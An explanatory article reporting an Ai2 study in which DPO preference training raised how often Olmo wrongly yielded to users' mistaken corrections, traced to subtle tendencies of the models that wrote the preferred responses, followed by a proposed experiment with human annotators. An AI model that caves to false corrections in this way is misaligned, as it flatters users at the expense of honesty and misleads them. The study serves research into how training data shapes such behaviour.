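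The seven-billion-parameter Olmo model gave in 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent of the time after DPO. Ai2 had made about half of the preference pairs for this version with the two Qwen models and most of the rest with GPT-4.1 as judge, so the team could train on each part separately. The Qwen pairs alone raised the rate to 35 percent, while the GPT-judged pairs had less than half the effect of the full dataset. When the team swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the Qwen pairs, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

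Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred responses, wrongly gave in to user corrections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. DPO apparently taught Olmo this difference through thousands of responses that looked harmless. Reading the data would not have revealed the cause. Only 11 conversations included a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs barely helped.

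To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of models. They compared how often each trained model gave in with

ln(s_C / s_R)

Here s_C is how often the writer of the preferred responses gave in, and s_R is the same rate for the writer of the rejected ones. This one number accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between the trained models. At 40 GPU-hours each, 15 training runs would cost about $1,200, not counting generating the responses.

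The experiment used only AI-written pairs, so it provides no direct evidence about human annotators. It does suggest that a small, consistent tendency in people's choices could affect a model even if no single choice looked wrong. A university could test this with a similar experiment in which a small model writes 5,000 pairs of responses and two groups of people judge them all. The groups could follow different instructions, or come from different countries and follow the same instructions.

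At $1.30 per judgement, the 10,000 judgements would cost $13,000. A difference of more than about two percentage points in how often the groups chose the blunter response would be unlikely to arise by chance. The team would then train several models on each group's choices, because the random seed alone can change the results. For Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model, the average score after the imitation stage ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across three seeds. Training five models for each group would cost about $800.

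Such an experiment could show that changing the instructions makes a small model blunter, and by how much. The effect might be larger or smaller in a much bigger model. The experiment couldn't show that a particular company's instructions had shaped its product, because that would require the company to publish them and let outsiders test the training.
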